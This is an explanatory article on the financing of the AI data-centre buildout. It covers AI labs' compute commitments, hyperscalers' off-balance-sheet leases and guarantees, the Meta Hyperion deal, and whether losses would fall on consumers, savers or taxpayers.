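# AI companies' debt and compute commitments, and whether consumers would bear the cost

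## What is the worry about AI debt and consumers?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, large buildings full of specialised processors (AI chips, or GPUs) that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Since about 2024, the companies that develop and host AI have been building data centres faster than they can fund them from their own profits. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and should spend roughly twice that in 2026, according to Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, in *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of this spending with cash from their businesses. Now they also borrow, and have borrowed about $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles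 US markets* (2026).

Critics say that if the companies building AI do not earn enough to cover what they owe, ordinary people will pay through higher prices for AI and gadgets, higher electricity bills, smaller pensions or higher taxes. Others expect lenders and shareholders to lose their money while everyone else gets cheap computing.

### Who builds, who rents and who lends

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known AI labs, meaning companies whose main business is developing frontier AI models. They sell subscriptions and pay-per-use access to their models, and they rent most of the computing power these services run on. Some of it comes from hyperscalers, the five giants named above, which build and rent out computing power on a vast scale. Some comes from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent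 them out. The chips come from chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, followed by Broadcom and AMD. Property developers build many of the data centers and lease them out. The lenders are banks, bond buyers, and private credit funds, which lend money from pension plans, insurers and wealthy people.

The labs could not borrow on this scale on their own. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so when they rent a hyperscaler's machines they are in effect also renting its creditworthiness. Lenders care a lot about who the tenant is. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's talk on the paper, compares a data-centre lease to a corporate bond.

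### What the money buys

Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia, estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion, and substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. The equipment inside costs $5.6 billion, more than two thirds of the total, assuming AI chips take up 70 per cent of the capacity at $40 million per megawatt. The total works out at $41 billion per gigawatt, which may be too low, since The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* gives $50 to $60 billion for 2026.

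Suppose a developer owns the same campus's building and power works, worth $2.6 billion, and rents them to a hyperscaler that brings its own machines, which is a common split. Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing against such property at 70 to 80 per cent of its value. At 75 per cent, the developer has $1.95 billion of debt and $0.65 billion of equity. The developer must repay the debt with interest on fixed dates, however the business does. Equity is the owners' stake, which is whatever remains after the lenders are repaid, so the owners lose first. If the property had to be sold for $2 billion, the lenders would get all their money back and the owners would lose nearly all they put in. At $1.5 billion, the owners would have nothing and the lenders would be $0.45 billion short.

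The hyperscaler's lease is a contract to pay rent on the building for a set number of years. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something later, such as an AI lab's contract to buy five years of computing from the hyperscaler. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. It includes debt, but it usually leaves out a lease that has not started, or a promise to buy computing next year even if the company cannot get out of paying.

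Van Nieuwerburgh then applies the campus's cost per gigawatt to announced and planned projects across the United States, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 to today's roughly 50. Adding all 200 would cost $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that is about 2.8 per cent of GDP annually, assuming the economy grows 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. This is a larger share than for any of the earlier buildouts in the comparison.

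| Buildout in the United States | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The last row is a projection that assumes developers finish everything they have announced. If they built half, the share would be about 1.4 per cent, between electrification and the highways. In another respect the projection is too low, because it counts the cost of each campus's machines only once, and chips wear out or fall behind within a few years. The railway figure is an average over 25 years, so it cannot support the claim in Columbia Business School's write-up of the paper that the AI buildout is larger than the railway boom "at its peak".

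A share of GDP is also different from a contribution to growth, though people often confuse the two. Van Nieuwerburgh credits AI infrastructure with essentially all US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists attributed a much smaller part of growth to it in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points. Much of the equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports. Still, even a third of growth is a lot to lose, and a sudden halt in building would hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

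### One dollar, from a subscriber to a bondholder

Hepp describes a June 2026 deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow for it. The SPV was to raise $35 billion, buy chips with the money and lease them to Anthropic.

A subscriber pays Anthropic a dollar for Claude. Some of it goes to staff and research, and some goes to the SPV as rent for the chips. The SPV uses the rent to pay the holders of its notes, which are essentially bonds. It pays holders of senior notes before holders of junior notes. Funds that buy this sort of debt often get their money from pension plans or insurers, so a cent or two of the dollar could conceivably end up in the subscriber's own pension.

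If the subscriber and a million others cancel, Anthropic still owes the same rent, which it has to pay from other sales or from cash its shareholders have put in. If it cannot, the SPV sells the chips, and Broadcom, which manufactures them, has promised to cover the difference if they sell for less than the outstanding debt. Hepp calls the senior notes a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes a claim on the chips. Anthropic's shareholders, Broadcom's shareholders and the junior noteholders can all lose money before a senior noteholder does. None of them has a contract that lets them bill the subscriber, so if consumers do pay for a shortfall, they pay indirectly.

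### The case that the public pays

In June 2026, Sarah Myers West warned a US Senate committee of a race in which Americans "absorb all of the downside risks" (West 2026, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry. Her argument has three steps, and each could be wrong independently of the others.

The worry starts with large, fixed payments. West lists OpenAI's computing contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon, and $22 billion with CoreWeave. These payments do not shrink when sales fall short, though how fixed they are depends on the contract terms. Hepp notes that a ten-year contract gives a lender little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

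The worry is then that AI revenue may not cover the payments. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify $5 trillion of investment. It compares this with the $13 billion that OpenAI earned in 2025 and Anthropic's $4 billion. But by March 2026, it notes, each company was reporting annualised revenue of $19 billion, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Their combined $38 billion was about 6 per cent of J.P. Morgan's threshold, not counting what the hyperscalers earn from AI. OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2030, and Anthropic expected a small profit no sooner than 2029.

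West also cites customers' doubts as evidence of a shortfall. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and its chief operating officer said the cost was becoming harder to justify. But Uber's overspending was also revenue for its AI suppliers, so the example counts both for and against a shortfall. Stronger evidence comes from a survey by the consultancy Bain, also in the testimony, in which nearly 40 per cent of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected.

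In the last step, ordinary people bear the shortfall. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that "private" credit is largely the public's money, because the funds invest on behalf of retirement accounts, life insurers and pension plans. Households are even more exposed through shares, and a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could wipe out over $20 trillion of American household wealth. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust mostly confined to the technology industry, as in 2000, from an economy-wide crash in which frightened lenders also cut off businesses unrelated to AI. West adds that the public could pay through rising prices and a government rescue. Senator Elizabeth Warren says in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) that the public must not be "left holding the bag".

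### The case that investors pay

Consumers could come out ahead even if the AI companies have overbuilt. Ben Thompson argued this in November 2025 in *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He assumed that AI was a bubble and thought that recession and bankruptcies would almost certainly follow. But the telecoms companies that went bankrupt around 2001 left their fibre in the ground, and the modern internet runs on it. Fierce Network's *America's AI bubble consolation prize* points out that the railway mania also ruined investors but left the track. Whoever buys a bankrupt company's assets for very little needs to earn back very little from customers.

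Users might not notice if one supplier went under. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that if the company failed, others would carry on "servicing customers" and the "economy would be fine", according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*. Altman has an interest in saying so, but a stress test by Hepp, who does not, gives the idea some support. In that test, a severe fall in AI debt and share prices would produce perhaps $60 to $140 billion of realised losses on loans and bonds, mostly outside the banks, in funds that do not depend on short-term borrowing. Such losses emerge slowly and are less likely to set off a panic like that of 2008.

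Thompson has since moved to a different objection. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), by March 2026 he no longer saw a bubble, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use so much more computing than chatbots do. If he is right, AI companies will earn enough revenue to meet their commitments, leaving no shortfall for anyone to bear.

The reassuring comparison with fibre is weak because chips don't last as long. Thompson concedes that hyperscalers write chips off over about five years, and that the lasting gains would have to come from power plants and chip factories. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, only $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion goes on things that might last decades. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, recalls the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the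 dot-com crash, each of which ended in a recession. After the canal mania, people who owned no canal shares also lost their jobs.

### Five ways a consumer could pay

Investors and the public overlap, although both camps talk about them as separate groups. Consumers could bear losses in several roles, so it helps to consider each role separately.

Consumers might face higher prices for AI subscriptions or worse service. West says that AI companies are selling below cost, which would leave room for price increases later. Consumers also compete with data centres for the components in their devices, and Ramzanali reports that AI building has already caused supply problems for products such as iPhones. They also share an electricity grid with the new data centres. West told the senators that wholesale power prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267 per cent in five years. Household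 bills would not necessarily rise by the same percentage, because households do not buy at wholesale prices and their bills also cover wires and power that the utility arranged long before.

Consumers could also lose money as savers. A Gallup survey quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) found that 62 per cent of Americans owned stocks in 2025. Others are exposed without having chosen it. West notes that the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have money in a fund, run by the private credit firm Blue Owl, that has helped finance a Meta data centre in Louisiana. According to Markus' Academy, pension funds and insurers would pass losses to households in general, while private credit would pass them mainly to wealthier ones.

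Taxpayers would pay only if a government stepped in. Four senators raised that possibility in a January 2026 letter, described in Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had rejected the idea two months earlier, writing that "Taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions". Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that another OpenAI executive had suggested a role for government in financing the technology the day before Altman's statement.

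Savers and taxpayers would pay in a bust, but any extra that device buyers and electricity customers are paying now is due to the boom, because data centres are bidding for memory chips and power. A collapse in building would relieve some of that pressure. In testimony, West covers both kinds of cost and says openly that much of the harm would come even if AI succeeds. That may well be true, but that harm would not be a result of the debt going bad.

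An investor's loss does not automatically cause a price rise. When a bond defaults, its holder loses money, but the default itself does not change anyone's subscription price. The amounts also differ. If the price of a $20-a-month AI plan rose by half, the subscriber would pay $120 more a year. Ramzanali puts the seven largest technology companies at 35 per cent of the US stock market. If their shares fell by 40 per cent and nothing else moved, someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the market would lose $7,000, at least until the shares recovered.

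## How much have the AI companies promised to pay?

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to count because it had to disclose its contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its 2 November filing, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The total was $900.9 billion in a version filed eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

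Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate it would bring in $68 billion a year, so the company has promised roughly thirteen years of its current revenue. The burden is lighter than that figure suggests, because the payments run until 2045 and Anthropic gets computing in return. Similarly, a tenant who spends a third of her income on rent and signs a twenty-year lease has promised almost seven years' income, but she isn't bankrupt as long as she can pay each year's rent when it falls due.

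### When Anthropic has to pay

A payment due years from now is a smaller burden than the same payment today, because money set aside for it earns interest in the meantime. At 8 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now. If Anthropic paid its $895 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, starting a year from now, the payments would be worth about $600 billion today at the same rate. But each instalment would be $89.5 billion, more than the $68 billion that Anthropic currently earns in a year.

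The filing of 10 November gives dates that can replace the assumption of equal instalments. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. It expects the running total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. The table below assumes even payments within each period.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year | Value today at 8% |
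|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $68 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $312 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $192 billion |
| Total | $900.9 billion | | $572 billion |

The present value is close to the first estimate, but the yearly bills differ. The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The bills then average $117 billion a year through 2030, or 1.7 times that revenue, before falling.

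Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic spent about 58 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. To pay $117 billion a year at the same ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its present pace. Three more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate of 47 per cent would be enough, but growth is already slowing, down from 144 per cent in the second quarter.

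Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that AI labs must arrange computing years before they know how much revenue it will bring. A lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors, and one that orders too much cannot pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects to do worse only about one time in ten. He said this before Anthropic signed its largest contracts, with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April.

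Anthropic can afford the first year. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. On 20 November it closed its share sale, at 1.127 billion shares for $83 each, or about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3 per cent of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier. Anthropic also planned to raise $26 billion in a private placement at the same time.

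If the placement raised that much, Anthropic has about $250 billion before fees. That would cover every payment in the table until early 2029 even with no revenue, but would leave nothing for staff or other expenses. Later payments depend on money from customers or new investors.

### What Anthropic could get out of

The firmest promises are to three cloud companies. Anthropic owes them at least $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the November 2 total, whether or not it uses the capacity.

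| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | None for using less: it pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

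The Google and Amazon contracts both include a true-up, a payment for any shortfall in promised spending. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the other $21.3 billion. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that has not arrived. This may matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the AI chips it rents from others were running late.

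Another $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent of the total, is less certain because the contracts can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money, finding a site or getting permits, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If lenders stopped funding data centres, some suppliers could not build them. Anthropic might then not have to pay those suppliers, but it would also be short of computing. It would save little at first, because only $4.3 billion of these contracts falls due in the first 12 months.

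The total also excludes the $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that have no fixed price yet, most of it for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Including that amount brings the total above $1 trillion.

A binding commitment can be much smaller than the headline figure. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab formerly called xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share-sale filing: $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That comes to about $44 billion from July 2026, when the full price began. But either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion.

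### Why Anthropic lost money

Flexible computing like this is expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The SpaceX contract, at $3.75 billion a quarter, may well account for much of the short-term spending.

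So the loss came partly from committing to too little computing in advance. Customers wanted more than Anthropic had arranged, and it had to buy the rest at short notice. This gives a company a strong reason to sign more long contracts, which make each unit of computing cheaper but make it harder to cut spending if demand falls.

The net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.29 billion, after $66.3 billion in the second. Most of this was an accounting loss rather than money spent. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did those shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating result and the cash are better measures of whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers.

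Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time. But at the end of September, those who had been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. These are mostly businesses, which can cut their budgets quickly, and a year of very fast growth is weak evidence of how they would behave in a recession.

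### What OpenAI has promised

The best-known figure for OpenAI is much larger and less precise. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that would be $175 billion a year, three and a half times the revenue of about $50 billion a year that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI at the end of November 2026.

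Altman did not break down the $1.4 trillion figure, and the commitments in his post may not all be signed contracts. The four contracts that West listed for the Senate in June 2026, with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, total $610 billion. The list was incomplete, so the difference does not prove that Altman exaggerated. OpenAI's commitments are 28 times its annual revenue if they total $1.4 trillion, and about 12 times if they total $610 billion, which is close to Anthropic's ratio.

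The comparison is also rough because Anthropic counts sales made through its partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue would be closer to $70 billion by Anthropic's method.

Together the two labs now earn about $118 billion a year. That is 18 per cent of the $650 billion J.P. Morgan's analysts thought the industry needed, up from 6 per cent in March. The shortfall that worries critics is still large, but it has been shrinking faster than most people expected.

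### What the Federal Reserve counted

The labs' suppliers have also made commitments. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its first close look at how companies are financing data centres. *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had together signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had also taken on more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for agreed capacity even if it does not use it. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount when a lease ends.

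None of this counts as debt on the companies' balance sheets, and their recorded debt is far smaller. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said on 16 November that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the same debt above $800 billion by the middle of the year, so the date is in some doubt, but the sources agree on the rough size. Barr also said that the other obligations had grown faster than the debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

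The Fed warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", so it would be misleading to add them and say that seven companies owe almost $4 trillion. A company that has borrowed $100 records about $100 of debt, which excludes future interest. For a fifteen-year lease, the Fed's total includes all fifteen years of rent at face value. If the $1 trillion of leases ran for fifteen years at an even rent, they would be worth about $570 billion today at a discount rate of 8 per cent, or less if the rent did not start for a year or two.

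The Fed also looked at borrowing by everyone who builds or equips data centres. Debt issues tied to what it calls "advanced computing" had reached more than $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. This borrowing made up less than 6 per cent of the investment-grade bonds issued by companies outside finance in 2023, and about 31 per cent in 2026. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds fairly safe, so cautious investors tend to own them.

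The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. The $800 billion figure is a different measure because it covers only seven companies and includes what they borrowed for other purposes. The $1.1 trillion is also incomplete because private credit funds do not have to publish their loans.

### What the $3 trillion consists of

The Fed published the $3 trillion figure without listing the contracts behind it. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reconstructed the figure from the filing each of the seven companies made closest to 30 June 2026.

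| Type of promise | Total | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | |

The rebuilt total is slightly higher than the roughly $3.07 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors read off the Fed's chart. Nearly all of the difference is in leases, which total about $1.0 trillion in the chart. The two figures for purchase contracts and guarantees combined are within $25 billion of each other, although the Fed did not specify what it included in its figure. Because both counts start from the same filings, comparing them checks the arithmetic but not whether the companies described their contracts fully.

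Alphabet's $707 billion is more than a fifth of the total, but not all of it is for AI. It covers supply, energy and content contracts, and Alphabet would be buying content for YouTube even without the AI boom. The three largest items in the table, from Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, together make up about 41 per cent of the total. Unlike the labs, these companies are very profitable and have other businesses to pay from.

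Guarantees make up only about 4 per cent of the rebuilt total, though they attract most of the attention because they tie a strong company to a weak one. Counting a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which Nvidia signed in August, too late to be included, would raise the share to about 7 per cent. These amounts are maximums, and a guarantor pays nothing unless the tenant or borrower it backs fails. The other 96 per cent of the rebuilt total is the seven companies' own bills, which they have to pay even if every customer stays financially healthy.

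The Fed was mainly interested in how losses could spread. A ceiling is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but a poor estimate of what the companies will actually pay.

### Why the promises cannot be added together

Anthropic's $0.9 trillion, OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and the Fed's $3 trillion overlap, so adding them to get more than $5 trillion would overstate what the industry owes. Much of that total would be the same spending, counted again at each stage between the lab and the factory.

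Suppose a lab promises a cloud company $100 for computing. To supply it, the cloud company signs a $30 lease with a property developer and orders $50 of chips. The chipmaker then promises $20 to the factory that will make them. The promises add up to $200, but only $100 has to come from the lab's customers. If the lab pays, its $100 covers all the other promises. If the lab pays nothing, the cloud company still owes $80 and has to find the money elsewhere. If the cloud company fails too, the same $80 loss passes to the developer and the chipmaker, so it should be counted only once.

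The real contracts overlap in the same way. Anthropic's $110 billion promise to Amazon is also part of Amazon's backlog, the orders its cloud customers have signed but not yet used. Sean puts it at about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion that Amazon reported at the end of September. Amazon needs buildings and equipment to deliver the computing, and its contracts for those are included in the Fed's $3 trillion. Outsiders cannot simply subtract the overlap because, as Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only inside bigger totals.

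Borrowing makes the overlap worse. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) borrows to buy equipment and leases it to Anthropic with Broadcom's support. The rent is Anthropic's commitment, the loan is the SPV's debt, and the support is Broadcom's guarantee, so adding up all three counts the same equipment three times.

The figures overlap only partly, because Microsoft, Meta and the others also build data centres for themselves and for customers who are not AI labs. Meta's data centres, for instance, serve its own apps and advertising. The total is therefore between the largest single figure and the sum of them all, and the published figures are not detailed enough to narrow that range.

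## How are data centres financed without the debt showing on the tenant's books?

Meta will be the only tenant of Hyperion, a data-centre campus under construction in Louisiana, but it owns just a fifth of the campus. A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed about $27 billion for the project. Meta has promised up to $28 billion to protect the lenders, about a quarter of all the guarantees that Cape Fear Advisors found behind the Fed's $3 trillion. Meta's own bonds came to $58.75 billion at the end of March 2026, and that figure would have been almost 50% higher if Meta had borrowed for Hyperion directly.

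### Who owns Hyperion and who lent the money

Meta started the project alone, then in October 2025 sold 80 per cent of it to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and kept 20 per cent. The partners agreed to split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, according to Meta's quarterly report for the first three months of the year (Meta, 2026), so Meta's share is about $5.4 billion and the funds' share is about $21.6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of the 80 per cent stake at only about $2.5 billion, and lenders supplied most of the rest.

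Hyperion's budget probably leaves out the AI chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power works for a campus of its size, just over two gigawatts, would cost about $27 billion. The equipment inside would cost perhaps $58 billion more, and Meta would have to pay for that separately.

Beignet raised its money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds, which S&P Global Ratings rated A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, 2025). S&P grades borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and A+ is one notch below its grade for Meta. The vehicles in the deal are "bankruptcy-remote", meaning they are designed to stay out of any bankruptcy of their owners. The bondholders therefore have no general claim on Meta and depend on the rent and Meta's specific promises.

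Some of those promises cover construction. According to findvalue23 in *Study*, an investing blog that draws on S&P's analysis, Meta pays for cost overruns once spending passes 105 per cent of the budget. On a budget of $27 billion, the venture therefore covers at most the first $1.35 billion of overruns. Meta also has to start paying rent in June 2029 even if the campus is late, though it gets credits that it can recover gradually afterwards.

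The rent for the first four years is about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Meta can then renew the lease four times, for four years each, which would extend it to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal, Meta can give up all or part of the campus.

### What happens if Meta leaves

A four-year lease is normally too short to borrow against. The developer from the first section borrowed $1.95 billion to build a 200-megawatt data centre. Repaying that over 15 years at 6.5 per cent interest costs about $207 million a year. After four years the developer would still owe about $1.6 billion, and if the tenant left then, the lender would be relying on what the next tenant or buyer would pay.

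American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, which avoided the problem. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) explains that AI has shortened them because the main equipment lasts only four to six years. Each time the chips need replacing, the tenant has to decide whether it is still worth installing new ones in the building.

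Meta reassured its lenders with a residual value guarantee, which applies if Meta leaves at a renewal date. The guaranteed value, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, including all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) describes a "heated bidding war" among lenders once Meta had agreed to the guarantee.

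Suppose Meta leaves in 2033 and the threshold has fallen to $24 billion (an invented figure). Meta pays nothing if the campus is worth $30 billion, $10 billion if it is worth $14 billion, and $20 billion if demand for data centres has collapsed and it is worth $4 billion. Even in that last case Meta might prefer to leave, because staying for the remaining 16 years at the same rent would cost $49 billion, or about $31 billion after discounting at 6 per cent. But Meta would have to pay the most to leave when demand is weak, which is also when it would want to leave.

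| Party | What it has | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | $27.3 billion of debt, repaid from Meta's rent | Part of their money, if Meta cannot pay, or if the guarantee's conditions are not met and the campus sells badly |
| Blue Owl's funds | 80 per cent of the ownership | Their stake, before the bondholders lose anything |
| Meta | 20 per cent of the ownership, and the right to use the campus or leave | Its stake, four years of rent, and up to $28 billion on leaving |

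So Meta keeps most of the risk that AI will need less computing than expected. The bondholders take the risk that Meta will be unable to meet its commitments. Blue Owl's funds take the first losses that Meta has not promised to cover, and they gain if the campus ends up worth much more than the debt.

### Why Meta does not record the debt

Under US accounting rules, a company must consolidate any entity it controls, which means adding all of that entity's assets and debts to its own. Control of an ordinary subsidiary usually means owning more than half the shares. A company must consolidate a vehicle like Hyperion's if it has power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and also stands to take a significant share of its losses or gains.

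Meta clearly meets the part of the consolidation test about losses. It puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, made up of $2.37 billion already invested, the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee, and roughly $3.3 billion it still has to contribute. So whether it must consolidate the venture depends on who has power over it. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it argues that the decisions that most affect the venture are those about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it does not control them. It therefore concludes that "we are not the primary beneficiary", the accounting term for the party that has to consolidate.

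Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements that were unusually hard to check. The label does not mean that EY found anything wrong. EY called the work "especially challenging", according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a bond-market magazine. The column argues that another auditor could decide the other way on a similar deal, which would put all of the debt on the tenant's balance sheet.

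A tenant records a lease as a liability only when the lease begins, which is when the landlord hands over the building. Until then the tenant has to disclose the rent in the notes to its accounts but does not count it as debt. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, three times what it owed on its bonds. The rule's rationale is that the landlord has not delivered anything yet, which is a bit less convincing for Hyperion if, as findvalue23 reports, Meta has to pay rent in 2029 whether or not the buildings are finished.

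Even then, Meta will probably record only part of the cost. A lease liability includes a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 per cent. If the rent stays level and Meta discounts it at 6 per cent, four years of rent would produce a liability of about $10.7 billion, and twenty years about $35.3 billion.

A similar test applies to the guarantee. A company records most guarantees at fair value as soon as it makes them. A residual value guarantee inside a lease is an exception, and the tenant records it only if a payment is "probable". Moody's points out that money is due only if the lease ends and the building is worth less than the threshold. Meta says payments are "not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded".

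A company that sees a 60 per cent chance of renewing can therefore leave both the renewals and the guarantee off its balance sheet, because renewing isn't reasonably certain and leaving isn't probable. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two liabilities "is certain to materialize". This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus holds its value. It would be fairer to say that Meta will either pay for many more years or depend on the campus's market value to keep the cost of leaving low.

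Meta's positions are a little awkward together. It is not sure enough of staying to count the later rent, or sure enough of having to pay if it leaves to count the guarantee, yet it treats the decisions that would follow its departure as the most important ones at the campus. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, since an unlikely event can matter most if enough money depends on it, but each judgement produces the smaller liability.

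### El Paso

Meta repeated the arrangement in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with funds managed by BlackRock. Meta (2026) estimated development costs at about $14 billion, covering buildings, power, cooling and connections but not chips. Meta contributed land and half-built works worth $2.3 billion, BlackRock's funds paid in $4.9 billion, and Meta then withdrew $1 billion, leaving the funds with roughly 80 per cent and Meta with 20 per cent. The leases again run for four years with four possible extensions. The guarantee starts at about $13 billion.

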